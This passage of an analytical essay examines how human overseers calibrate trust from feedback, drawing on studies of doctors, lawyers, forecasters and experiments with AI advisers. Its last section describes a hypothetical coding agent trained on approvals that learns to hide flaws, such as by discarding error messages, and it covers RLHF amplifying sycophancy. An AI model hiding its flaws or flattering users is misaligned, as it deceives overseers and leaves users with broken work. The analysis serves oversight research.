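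The difference may come from how responsible physicians feel. A physician who prescribed the warfarin may feel that they caused the bleed, while primary care physicians usually send patients to somebody else for a colonoscopy. It may also depend on how often similar cases recur. An obstetrician soon has another delivery to think about, but a physician with few atrial fibrillation patients may go months without a good result to weigh against the memory of the bad one. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

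Doctors often don't hear about the failures. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes research in which physicians who performed colonoscopies very often didn't know that a patient had gone to hospital within a week. *Splenic Perforation Following Colonoscopy* cites a study that found more complications by contacting patients after 30 days than were raised at the hospital's own safety conferences. These physicians have the same problem as a code reviewer who notices one failure in five.

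### Doctors' probabilities

Prescriptions and deliveries show what doctors did, but not how sure they were. In 1981 Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead tested calibration by asking physicians to estimate the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 patients with a cough. The physicians' highest estimates averaged about 88%, but fewer than one in five of those patients had pneumonia.

A physician who wrongly suspects pneumonia may prescribe antibiotics, see the patient recover, and never find out that it was a cold. The good outcome seems to confirm the diagnosis. Caution may also explain part of the gap, because missing pneumonia is worse than treating a cold as pneumonia.

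Doctors can improve quickly when someone tells them which of their decisions were wrong. In a field experiment, *Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (2026) found that doctors who received information about their prescribing errors later made fewer. About 86% of the reduction came from kinds of error the same doctor had made in the previous week, and the rest from new ones. The doctors were avoiding mistakes when they first wrote the prescription, not just correcting them after an alert. But they were told about specific errors, which is much more informative than learning that a patient got better or worse.

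### Therapists with a score for every session

Psychotherapists are an unusually good test of whether prompt, regular feedback on outcomes is enough for people to improve. For *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues studied 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at an American university's counselling centre. Before each session, patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms and daily life, and therapists could see the scores straight away. The records covered an average of nearly five years per therapist, and up to 18.

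Therapy patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But therapists did not get better with experience. Their patients' average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations with each additional year, which amounts to one fewer successful patient in every 148. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for how ill patients were at the start, caseload size and several other possible causes. More experienced therapists did have slightly fewer patients drop out in the first two sessions.

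The decline is too small to worry about, and it may not be general. FORRT's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, part of a database of replications, lists a 2022 study by Germer and colleagues that found largely no association between experience and results. More importantly, years of scores did not produce the improvement one would expect from practice.

Goldberg and colleagues note that 39% of the therapists improved. This is weak evidence that a minority learned from the scores, because luck alone would make many therapists appear to improve. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer in the data, and the estimated yearly changes ranged from −5.6 to +4.6 standard deviations, which is far too wide to reflect real changes in skill.

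A patient's score shows how the patient feels, but not which of the therapist's decisions helped. The centre also let therapists decide how to use the scores. Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues reported that therapists improved slightly with experience at an agency that did more to help them learn from such data.

Therapists may grow more confident without getting better results, which would be entrenchment. Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey of over 4,000 therapists in which most felt that they were developing professionally, and those with 15 or more years in practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to consider their work effective. But the surveyed therapists, many of whom worked in other settings, were not the ones whose results were measured, so the survey can't show that any particular therapist became more confident without improving.

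### Lawyers who remember winning

Lawyers routinely forecast their own results, because clients need to know whether to settle. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American lawyers to name the minimum result they would count as a win in an upcoming case and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The researchers then compared these estimates with what happened.

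On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of success and succeeded 57% of the time. The errors were larger among the least and most confident lawyers, and ran in opposite directions. Lawyers who put their chance at 45% or less gave an average of 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers who put it above 75% gave an average of 81% but succeeded 63% of the time. Average confidence differed by 54 points between these two groups and success by only 15, so the lawyers also had limited ability to tell likely successes from likely failures.

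Lawyers with more than ten years of practice gave themselves a 63% chance of success and succeeded 55% of the time. Those with less experience gave themselves 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. Overconfidence seems to persist with experience, although the study compared different lawyers instead of following the same ones. Experienced lawyers may also take on harder cases, which could hide an improvement. The analysis excluded another 331 lawyers because their trials were postponed.

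The follow-up interviews may explain why the lawyers had learned so little from experience. The researchers asked them whether they had achieved their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was.

| Lawyers for | Forecast | Goal achieved | Lawyer said goal was achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendants | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% | 77% |
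| Criminal defendants | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 64% | 57% | 66% |

By their own account, the lawyers had succeeded slightly more often than they had forecast. A lawyer who tried to learn from that record would conclude that they had been a little too cautious. Like the managers who remembered better rankings than they had received, these lawyers could stay overconfident while taking every outcome into account as they remembered it. Two thirds of the lawyers who had missed their goal were somewhat or very pleased with the result.

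The kind of experience may matter more than the number of years. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite a Dutch study of criminal lawyers. In that study, specialists, who handled more cases of the same type each year, were better calibrated, but years in practice alone made no difference.

### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts whose confidence can be trusted. American forecasters have included probabilities in their public rain forecasts since 1965. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler published results for nearly 25,000 such forecasts made in Chicago over four years. The stated probabilities closely matched how often it rained, from the lowest forecasts to the highest. The forecasters used the whole scale rather than repeating Chicago's average chance of rain.

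Weather forecasters work in very good conditions for learning from feedback. Each day they write down a probability of rain, and within a day or so they learn whether it rained. They see the outcome whatever they predicted, and their forecast has no effect on the weather. Rain is also harder to redefine afterwards than a lawyer's minimum goal for a case. The Brier score, which an American meteorologist proposed in 1950, gave forecasters an agreed way to measure their accuracy.

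Feedback explains only part of this. Weather follows physical laws, and by the 1970s forecasters could start from probabilities that a computer had calculated from past data. A forecaster who copied well-calibrated guidance would look well calibrated too.

Better evidence that forecasters can learn comes from the Dutch town of Zierikzee, where a few forecasters began in 1980 to give probabilities for wind, visibility and rain. Murphy and Harald Daan found that the first year's probabilities tended to be too high, even though the forecasters saw the weather every day. After the researchers gave them a detailed analysis of their errors, the second year's forecasts were better calibrated. The study had no comparison group, so a second year of practice alone might have produced the same improvement.

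### Forecasting tournaments

Political forecasting was long an example of a field where experience did not improve judgment. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. They were overconfident, and those with more experience were no more accurate.

From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a government falling by a certain date. The organisers computed each forecaster's Brier score. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which each year named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. The superforecasters were well calibrated, and around 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next.

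These results show that people can forecast politics much better than Tetlock's experts had, but the two groups are not directly comparable. Many of the experts' questions were about events years away, while most tournament questions closed within months.

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability, which made them more accurate. In a 2016 analysis of all four years, Chang and colleagues found that people who practised more were also more accurate, apart from any effect of the course or general ability. But people chose how many questions to answer, and those who were doing well had more reason to continue.

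Satopää and colleagues later separated the forecasters' errors into bias, lack of information and noise, meaning random inconsistency in their judgements. The course, working in teams and the selection of the best forecasters were all associated with less noise. A forecaster whose score improves may therefore have the same biases as before and apply them more consistently.

Forecasting skill can transfer poorly to new subjects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity and the progress of AI. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated, but both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests. The superforecasters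 earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars, where the past is a better guide.

### Which part of the feedback matters

These groups differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some learn and others don't.

| Group | When the outcome arrives | Written, scored forecasts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Within a day or so | Yes | Well calibrated |
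| Tournament forecasters | Mostly within months | Yes | Accurate, especially the top 2% |
| Lawyers | After months or longer | No | Overconfident at all levels of experience |
| Therapists | Before the next session | No, only patients' scores | No improvement |
| Obstetricians | Within hours | No | Brief overreactions |
| Warfarin prescribers | After months, or never | No | Less prescribing for up to a year |

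Prompt feedback is clearly not enough to correct bias. Obstetricians and therapists both got results quickly, and neither group's record is encouraging. Quick feedback may even have caused the obstetricians' mistake, because the effect was strongest within 20 hours of the last complication. Tournament forecasters waited much longer for results and did well.

Both groups with good calibration recorded numerical forecasts, which somebody then scored. This prevents the mistake the lawyers made, since nobody can misremember a forecast of 80% that is on file. But every tournament forecaster received scores, so we can't tell from the tournaments how well they would have done without them. In Zierikzee, the analysis of errors coincided with an extra year of practice, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

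Repetition helps most when the cases are alike. A Chicago forecaster predicted rain in the same city thousands of times, while a lawyer might go from a building dispute to a medical claim. This pattern would fit the Dutch finding about specialists, although the specialists may also have been better lawyers to begin with.

Selection can make a group look as if it has learned when nobody has. In the Good Judgment Project, the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65. If scores followed a bell curve, the top 2% would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean in the year used to select them. The next year, without any learning, they should average about 1.6 standard deviations above it (0.65 × 2.4), since the other 0.8 came from luck.

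The superforecasters did better than expected and did not fall back towards the average. But the organisers had also put them in teams together, which may have improved their forecasts or motivated them to work harder. Their success is good evidence that scoring can find skilled people, but weaker evidence that it makes people more skilled.

### Which overseers resemble which profession

A reviewer who approves many small code changes and learns within hours if one crashes a website is most like an obstetrician. If the comparison holds, a crash will make the reviewer slightly too strict with the next change or two, and the effect will wear off by the following week. This overreaction would do little lasting damage, but years of crashes might not teach the reviewer to react less.

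A company that bans an agent from its databases after one serious deletion is more like the warfarin prescribers. The harm is memorable and someone clearly authorised it, while the benefits of letting the agent continue are spread over many uneventful days. An overreaction could last in this case, especially if the ban prevents anyone from seeing the agent do the work well.

People who rate an AI tutor's or counsellor's conversations resemble therapists. They can see at once whether a user seems satisfied, but it takes months to find out whether the user learned algebra or recovered from depression. People who approve an AI's hiring choices or business plans are more like lawyers. Each case is different, the result comes late, and success is defined so loosely that an overseer can decide afterwards that the result was what they wanted.

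Few overseers work like weather forecasters. Someone checking an AI's fraud alerts could come close if they wrote down a probability for each alert and investigators established the truth about every case within days, including those the overseer dismissed. Most approval systems accept only a yes or a no, so a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times leaves no stated confidence to compare with the results.

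Managers who decide what the next version of an agent can safely do face the same problem as the superforecasters asked about AI. Their record with earlier versions may be excellent, but the agent they are predicting has changed.

In a single day, an overseer can make some judgements that get quick feedback and others that rarely get any. A code reviewer learns within minutes whether a change passes its tests, and may become very good at predicting that. They may then feel just as sure about which changes will leak customers' data, although they have rarely found out whether such judgements were right.

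## Experiments in which people watch an AI succeed and fail

Experimenters who study AI can script every success and failure of a system and decide who hears about it, but they often observe each participant for less than an hour. Doctors and lawyers see years of outcomes, though researchers can seldom control which outcomes they see.

### An adviser with a track record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an AI's past mistakes affect people's willingness to follow its advice. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science and probability, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

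The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, it established a track record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants adopted its answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second never did. The fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about.

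| AI's record in four conversations | Followed in the fifth, correct answers shown | Followed in the fifth, no answers shown |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

When students got no feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive to them as one that had been right four times. With feedback, students adjusted, but most still followed the AI that had always been wrong. Some of that was guesswork, since these students were unsure, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such students would have switched answers by chance.

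The third experiment, with 420 students, gave a fairer comparison because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. They also made persuasion harder. The last question was now the one each student had been most confidently right about, and the AI argued for the wrong answer. Among students who talked to the AI and got feedback, 67% followed the helpful AI and 21% the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

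The 67% is less reassuring than it looks. Everyone who followed the AI on that question changed a right answer to a wrong one. These students had correctly learned from feedback that the AI was reliable, and they accepted its one false claim more often than students who had learned nothing about the AI.

That wasn't foolish, because they had seen the AI be right four times out of four, while their own confident answers were right only twice out of four. A common rule for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record, which gives the AI a 5/6 chance of being right next time and the student a 3/6 chance. If the two disagree about a question with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, the odds are 5 to 1 that the AI is right.

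Feedback therefore improved students' opinion of the AI as a whole without helping them tell this false claim from the true ones. The same could happen to someone who oversees a good AI system, because a better record gives them more reason to accept its next output, even when that output is wrong.

The fourth experiment used a newer AI model, adults recruited online and feedback throughout. When the AI disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a reliable increase. After a mixed record it was 55%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it, rather than building it up. However, an exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the AI had argued for the truth showed a rise from 74% to 90%, so people may gain some trust too. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects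 of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) simulated a single advising session. A human adviser's mistake lowered trust in the adviser, but an AI's visible correction of it did not raise trust in the AI.

### Noticing errors without blaming the AI

Students who got no feedback still noticed some of the AI's errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted the helpful AI's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful AI's answer 53% of the time. They also rated the helpful AI as wrong less often than the unhelpful one. But students who had resisted the unhelpful AI were just as likely to follow it on the last question as those who had not.

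Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If overseers think the same way, a reviewer could keep rejecting an agent's changes without losing trust in the agent, unless someone confirmed that the rejections were right.

Even students who saw the correct answers couldn't tell why the AI had been wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate instruction to mislead as about equally likely explanations for an AI that always argued for the wrong answer (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale), although the researchers had instructed it to mislead. Outcome feedback doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but an overseer should react very differently to an AI that makes mistakes than to one that works against its users.

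The students earned nothing for correct answers, so people with more at stake might learn faster. The researchers also had the AI agree with each student in exactly two of the first four conversations, whatever its record, which removed a clue that people normally use.

### Agreement in place of feedback

When people don't learn whether an AI was right, they judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict, with an AI's help, whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. The 301 people never learned the results. The first 20 cases were ones most people feel sure about. Three versions of the AI were all 70% accurate on these cases, but one agreed with the usual human answer 40% of the time, another 70% of the time and the third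 always.

All versions then gave the same advice on ten harder cases. People followed the AI more if it had agreed with them more, whether its advice was right or wrong. They also believed it was more accurate.

Agreement with an AI is useful evidence of the AI's accuracy if a person's confident answers are nearly always right. In this experiment, the most common answer was wrong in six of the 20 cases that people felt sure about. In such cases, an AI that shares people's mistakes will look better to them than one that could correct those mistakes. An overseer who sees no outcomes could therefore come to trust an AI because it shares their biases, and take each agreement as confirmation that both are right.

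A second experiment, with 466 people, tested whether information about accuracy would change this. After the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin told participants the AI's overall accuracy, either 50% or 80%, but not which answers had been wrong. Participants' reliance then depended on that figure, and previous agreement no longer had a detectable effect.

### Learning to discount an AI's confidence

Many AI systems report how confident they are in an answer, and the reported confidence is often consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Their 200 participants each completed 50 trials in about nine minutes. In each trial, they watched moving coloured dots for a second, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and were immediately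 shown whether it was.

The numbers of dots were actually equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Each participant saw one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten trials | Participants' accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
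| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Someone who knew the pattern from the start could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. With the overconfident AI, participants accepted 62% of wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of right answers. Feedback clearly improved their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a few minutes.

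Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an updating rule. It assumes that people convert the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is baseline trust, which determines what the person thinks when the AI reports 50% confidence, because the last term is then zero. The weight w is how much the AI's stated confidence affects the person's judgment. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it is more confident.

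After each trial, the person compares v with what happened, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

The difference g − v is the surprise. As in the Rescorla-Wagner model described earlier, a bigger surprise causes a bigger change. The learning rates α and β set how fast trust and weight change, and each can have different values after right and wrong answers.

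Suppose a participant starts with b = 0.6 and w = 0.6, close to the estimated averages. When the AI's stated confidence is 50%, this person thinks it has a 65% chance of being right. When the stated confidence is 90%, the person's estimate in log-odds is 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.2 ≈ 1.9, or an 87% chance.

Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence and is wrong. The surprise is −0.87. The estimated learning rates after an error by the overconfident AI were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for weight, so trust (b) falls to 0.20 and weight (w) to 0.50. The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the person gives it a 79% chance of being right. If the AI had been right the first time, the surprise would have been only 0.13 and the person's estimate would have risen to 91%.

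By the end, participants with the overconfident AI had an average b of −1.9, so they treated "50%" as about 13%. The rule correctly predicted 75% of participants' individual judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### When high confidence is a bad sign

The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they got no more than 60% right in the last 20 trials. With the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the other AIs.

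These people started with a positive w, like everyone else, and ended with an average w of about zero. On average, they had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned to treat it as a bad one, so feedback had removed their bias without giving them a better rule. An average of zero could also result from some people still trusting high confidence while others were beginning to distrust it.

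The successful learners adjusted w about 30 times as fast after an error as the non-learners did. That doesn't explain much by itself, because Li and Steyvers sorted people by their final performance. Only about 50 people saw the reversed AI. With more trials, some of the non-learners might have worked it out, but others might not have, like the students who ignored base rates for 200 rounds.

People can't make such corrections if they never learn which answers were right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The paper doesn't mention telling participants the answers. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the answer (high for a right one, low for a wrong one), but by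 only two points when the label was misleading. Feedback might not have helped much, because the labels fitted in eight puzzles and misled in seven, so participants could at best have learned to ignore them.

### Reported beliefs that don't move

Li and Steyvers inferred people's beliefs from their choices, while Biswas and colleagues asked their 240 participants directly. After each of 30 questions, participants estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right next time. They updated their beliefs about half as fast as Bayes' rule requires.

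The researchers compared these estimates with a Bayesian standard:

expected accuracy = (S × starting estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

S is the weight a person gives their starting estimate, expressed as a number of observations. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after seeing the AI give one right answer, or one wrong one. They calculated S from the replies when these were coherent, and otherwise generally set it to 10. The standard by which many participants were slow to update was therefore based partly on their own predictions of how they would react.

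*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same 7,200 trials and found that 67.3% of the reported estimates did not change after feedback. This is weaker evidence that beliefs persist than it appears, because people's beliefs can change without changing the estimates they report.

Rounding alone could produce many of these unchanged reports. Suppose a participant starts at 80%, with S = 10, and sees the AI succeed four times. By the formula, their belief rises to 81.8%, 83.3%, 84.6% and 85.7%. If they round to the nearest ten, they report 80, 80, 80 and 90, so three of the four reports are unchanged.

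Participants may also have waited for a change they thought worth reporting, or grown tired of moving the slider. They changed their reports in about 37% of the first three trials of a task and in roughly 30% of later ones. Tiredness would explain that decline, but so would proper learning, since each new result should matter less once a person has seen several.

Reports that changed moved at 95% of the Bayesian rate, compared with 49% for all reports. But an analysis of only the changed reports includes the jumps without the pauses before them. In the rounding example, the last report jumps by ten points when the belief has risen by about one. The 95% figure therefore doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly and sometimes forget to report it.

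Some participants never changed their estimates within any of the three tasks, so their average error was 29.5 points at both the start and the end of a task. The other participants' average error fell from 30.5 points to 21.1. The two groups had seen equally surprising feedback, so the first group's lack of change cannot be explained by the AI behaving as they expected.

These people may have learned nothing, or learned something they didn't report. Their later choices about when to let the AI answer could help show which, but Biswas and colleagues did not model beliefs and choices together. Even the others learned incompletely. The AI got exactly three, six or nine answers right out of ten, depending on the task, so anyone who kept count would have finished with no error.

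### Feedback compared with explanations

Developers often have an AI explain its reasoning to earn people's trust. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations with outcome feedback in two experiments with 800 and 711 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised each estimate after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw which factors had influenced the AI, some learned what the couple had decided, some got both, and some got neither. The results cover estimates for ten couples.

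The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, hears "80%" from the AI and settles on 60% has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight on that estimate is 0.5. Feedback increased this weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had a smaller effect, which was not reliable.

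The AI was more accurate than the average participant, so relying on it more was sensible. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, feedback mostly lowered people's trust in an AI that kept making mistakes. Together, these results suggest that feedback moves people towards the level of reliance that the AI's accuracy justifies, rather than just making them generally more trusting or more suspicious.

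However, the participants' predictions became only modestly more accurate. Ahn and colleagues conclude that greater trust in AI doesn't always bring an equally large improvement in performance.

### Do studies without feedback underestimate people?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that this result understates how well people can work with an AI, because most of the studies gave them no chance to learn. A typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice or outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 gave any participants feedback, and only three of those reported how people's use of the AI changed over time.

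Berger and colleagues reanalysed the results by whether participants got feedback. The table gives the team's performance minus that of its better member, in standard deviations, so a positive number means the team did better.

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | 0.30 |

A person who always copied an AI more accurate than they are would score zero. To score higher, people need to know when to overrule the AI. Berger and colleagues think explanations help people do this only if feedback also lets them learn how reliable the AI is.

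The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Neither of the positive figures is clearly different from zero, and the 0.30 comes from only 24 results. None of the 74 studies compared people who received feedback with people who didn't, so the studies with feedback may have used easier tasks. Ahn and colleagues made that comparison in a study outside this set. They found only modest gains in accuracy and no sign that feedback and explanations increased reliance more when combined.

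Berger and colleagues' criticism still limits what one can conclude from the older research, because a study that never tells people when they were wrong can't show that they are unable to learn from such feedback.

### What the experiments leave out

People usually become better judges of an AI when they find out immediately, in every case, whether it was right, though few overseers get feedback this quick and complete. The improvement is fairly consistent across these experiments, with exceptions such as the reversed confidence signal.

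| Study | Length | Feedback | AI answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Five conversations | Correct answer at once, or none | None, half or all of the first four |
| Li and Steyvers | 50 trials, about nine minutes | Correct verdict at once | 50% |
| Biswas and colleagues | 30 questions | Correct answer at once | 10%, 40% or 70%, by task |
| Ahn and colleagues | Ten scored predictions | Actual result at once, or none | The AI gave probabilities |
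| Lu and Yin | 30 predictions | None, or one overall accuracy figure | 20% to 50% |
| Fregosi and colleagues | 20 puzzles | None described | 50% |

These experiments mostly leave out chance. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment knew for certain that the AI had been right four times. Suppose they had instead been told only whether acting on its advice had worked, with the success rates from the coding example. Four pieces of unsound advice would all have succeeded 41% of the time (0.80⁴), and four pieces of sound advice 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so a student who saw four successes would have had odds of only 2 to 1 that the AI was the helpful one.

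Li and Steyvers' updating rule also gives a different result when outcomes are noisy, because it cannot distinguish success from soundness. If g recorded whether a code change had worked, a reviewer following the rule would eventually put the average change's chance of being sound at about 90%, which is the success rate, although only 70% of changes are sound.

The speed-dating study by Ahn and colleagues is a partial exception, because a couple's decision depends partly on chance and even a good prediction sometimes fails. People responded to those outcomes by relying more on an AI that was worth relying on. But they saw the result for every couple immediately, and ten results are too few to show whether chance would have misled them in the long run.

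When participants in these experiments got case-by-case feedback, they also saw the outcomes of AI decisions they had rejected. If those outcomes were hidden, trust would not change under Li and Steyvers' rule, so someone who distrusts an AI and blocks its work would go on distrusting it. If that person instead counted every blocked answer as wrong, as people may have done in the experiment with company profits, the rule would lower their trust each time and entrench the distrust.

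Feedback also came within seconds, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed. In the naval game described earlier, players often changed their attack when the defence had been at fault. Jones and colleagues add that real outcomes, such as those of job applications or business decisions, have many causes, so people can't easily attribute a failure to the AI's advice.

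Most of the AIs were also wrong far more often than a good system would be. In 50 trials with an AI that errs half the time, people see about 25 mistakes. If it erred one time in 20, they would see two or three and could easily miss a pattern. Under Li and Steyvers' rule, people learn from surprise, so a reviewer who expects success and nearly always sees it has little reason to change their mind.

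The experiments include outcomes, but a single session can't show what happens over months either. People may forget what they learned, stop paying attention or carry an old opinion over to a new version of the AI. The study of people reviewing AI-written code covered seven months, but it had no record of how the approved changes turned out.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether people grow surer of a wrong belief. They mainly measured how often people relied on the AI and how accurate people thought it was, not how sure people were of that opinion. Biswas and colleagues came closest by asking how much a single result would change people's minds, but they asked this only before each task, never after people had seen ten results.

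## When the AI is trained on the overseer's judgements

In the experiments with AI advisers, the AI stayed the same however people judged it. Outside the laboratory, developers can use people's approvals, rejections and ratings to train the next version, so both the overseer and the AI can learn. If a reviewer keeps approving a certain kind of mistake, the next version may make it more often or hide it better, and the reviewer then learns from the outcomes of that version's work.

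The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate an AI's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the AI to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

### Successes that stop being evidence

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent to make changes that appear to succeed, and an unsound change has an 80% chance of doing so. Making the change sound raises that chance to 95%. Hiding the flaw, for example by discarding an error message so that nothing crashes, might raise it to 93%. The two earn almost the same reward, so the agent will probably learn whichever is easier.

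In the worst case, the AI learns only to hide flaws. The likelihood ratio in the table is the success rate of sound changes divided by that of unsound changes.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes per 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Unsound changes that seem to succeed | 80% | 93% |
| All changes that seem to succeed | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19 | 0.95 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.02 |
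| Chance a change is sound after a success | 73.5% | 70.4% |
| Chance a change is sound after a failure | 37% | 62.5% |

The agent's record has improved, but the reviewer now learns almost nothing from a success. Failures have also become rarer and less informative. A reviewer would now need about 21,000 outcomes (four years' worth) instead of 640 (six weeks' worth) to notice that the share of sound changes had fallen from 70% to 50%.

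That assumes the reviewer knows that unsound changes now succeed 93% of the time. A reviewer who still thinks the figure is 80% would conclude that 96% of changes are sound, because an agent that good would have the same 94.4% success rate. For the reviewer who wrongly believed that 85% of changes were sound, an average week used to divide the odds in favour of that belief by 1.4, but would now multiply them by 2.2. The outcomes would therefore entrench the bias, even though the reviewer reasons the same way as before.

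More training on the same signal would hardly help, since fixing a well-hidden flaw would gain only two more points. Users would at least benefit if the flaws had become less harmful instead of harder to see.

### How training magnifies a slight preference

Raters can pass on a bias even if it is small. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically how this happens with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In the simplest case, where ratings depend on one feature of an answer and the reward model learns them perfectly, their equations reduce to

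odds of the feature after training = odds before × (odds that raters prefer it)^β

where β measures how hard training pursues reward instead of keeping the AI close to its original behaviour.

Suppose an agent hides errors in 20% of its changes (odds of 0.25). When raters compare two versions of a change, 55% of the time they choose the one that hides errors (odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22), because it seems to run more smoothly. After training, the agent would hide errors in 23% of changes with β = 1, 41% with β = 5, and 65% with β = 10.

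Training magnifies a slight lean towards good judgement in the same way. If only 45% of raters' choices favoured the version that hides errors, training with β = 10 would cut the share of such changes from 20% to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

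Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote a request rates the answers to it, because raters who share the user's mistake will prefer answers that repeat it. They didn't test this, but many overseers rate answers to their own requests.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind it, using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* says that this and other changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the new model slightly "off", but good ratings from users in trials persuaded the company to launch it. OpenAI withdrew the update after users complained. User ratings were a poor check on the update because they had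 also been used to train it.

### More convincing, but no more correct

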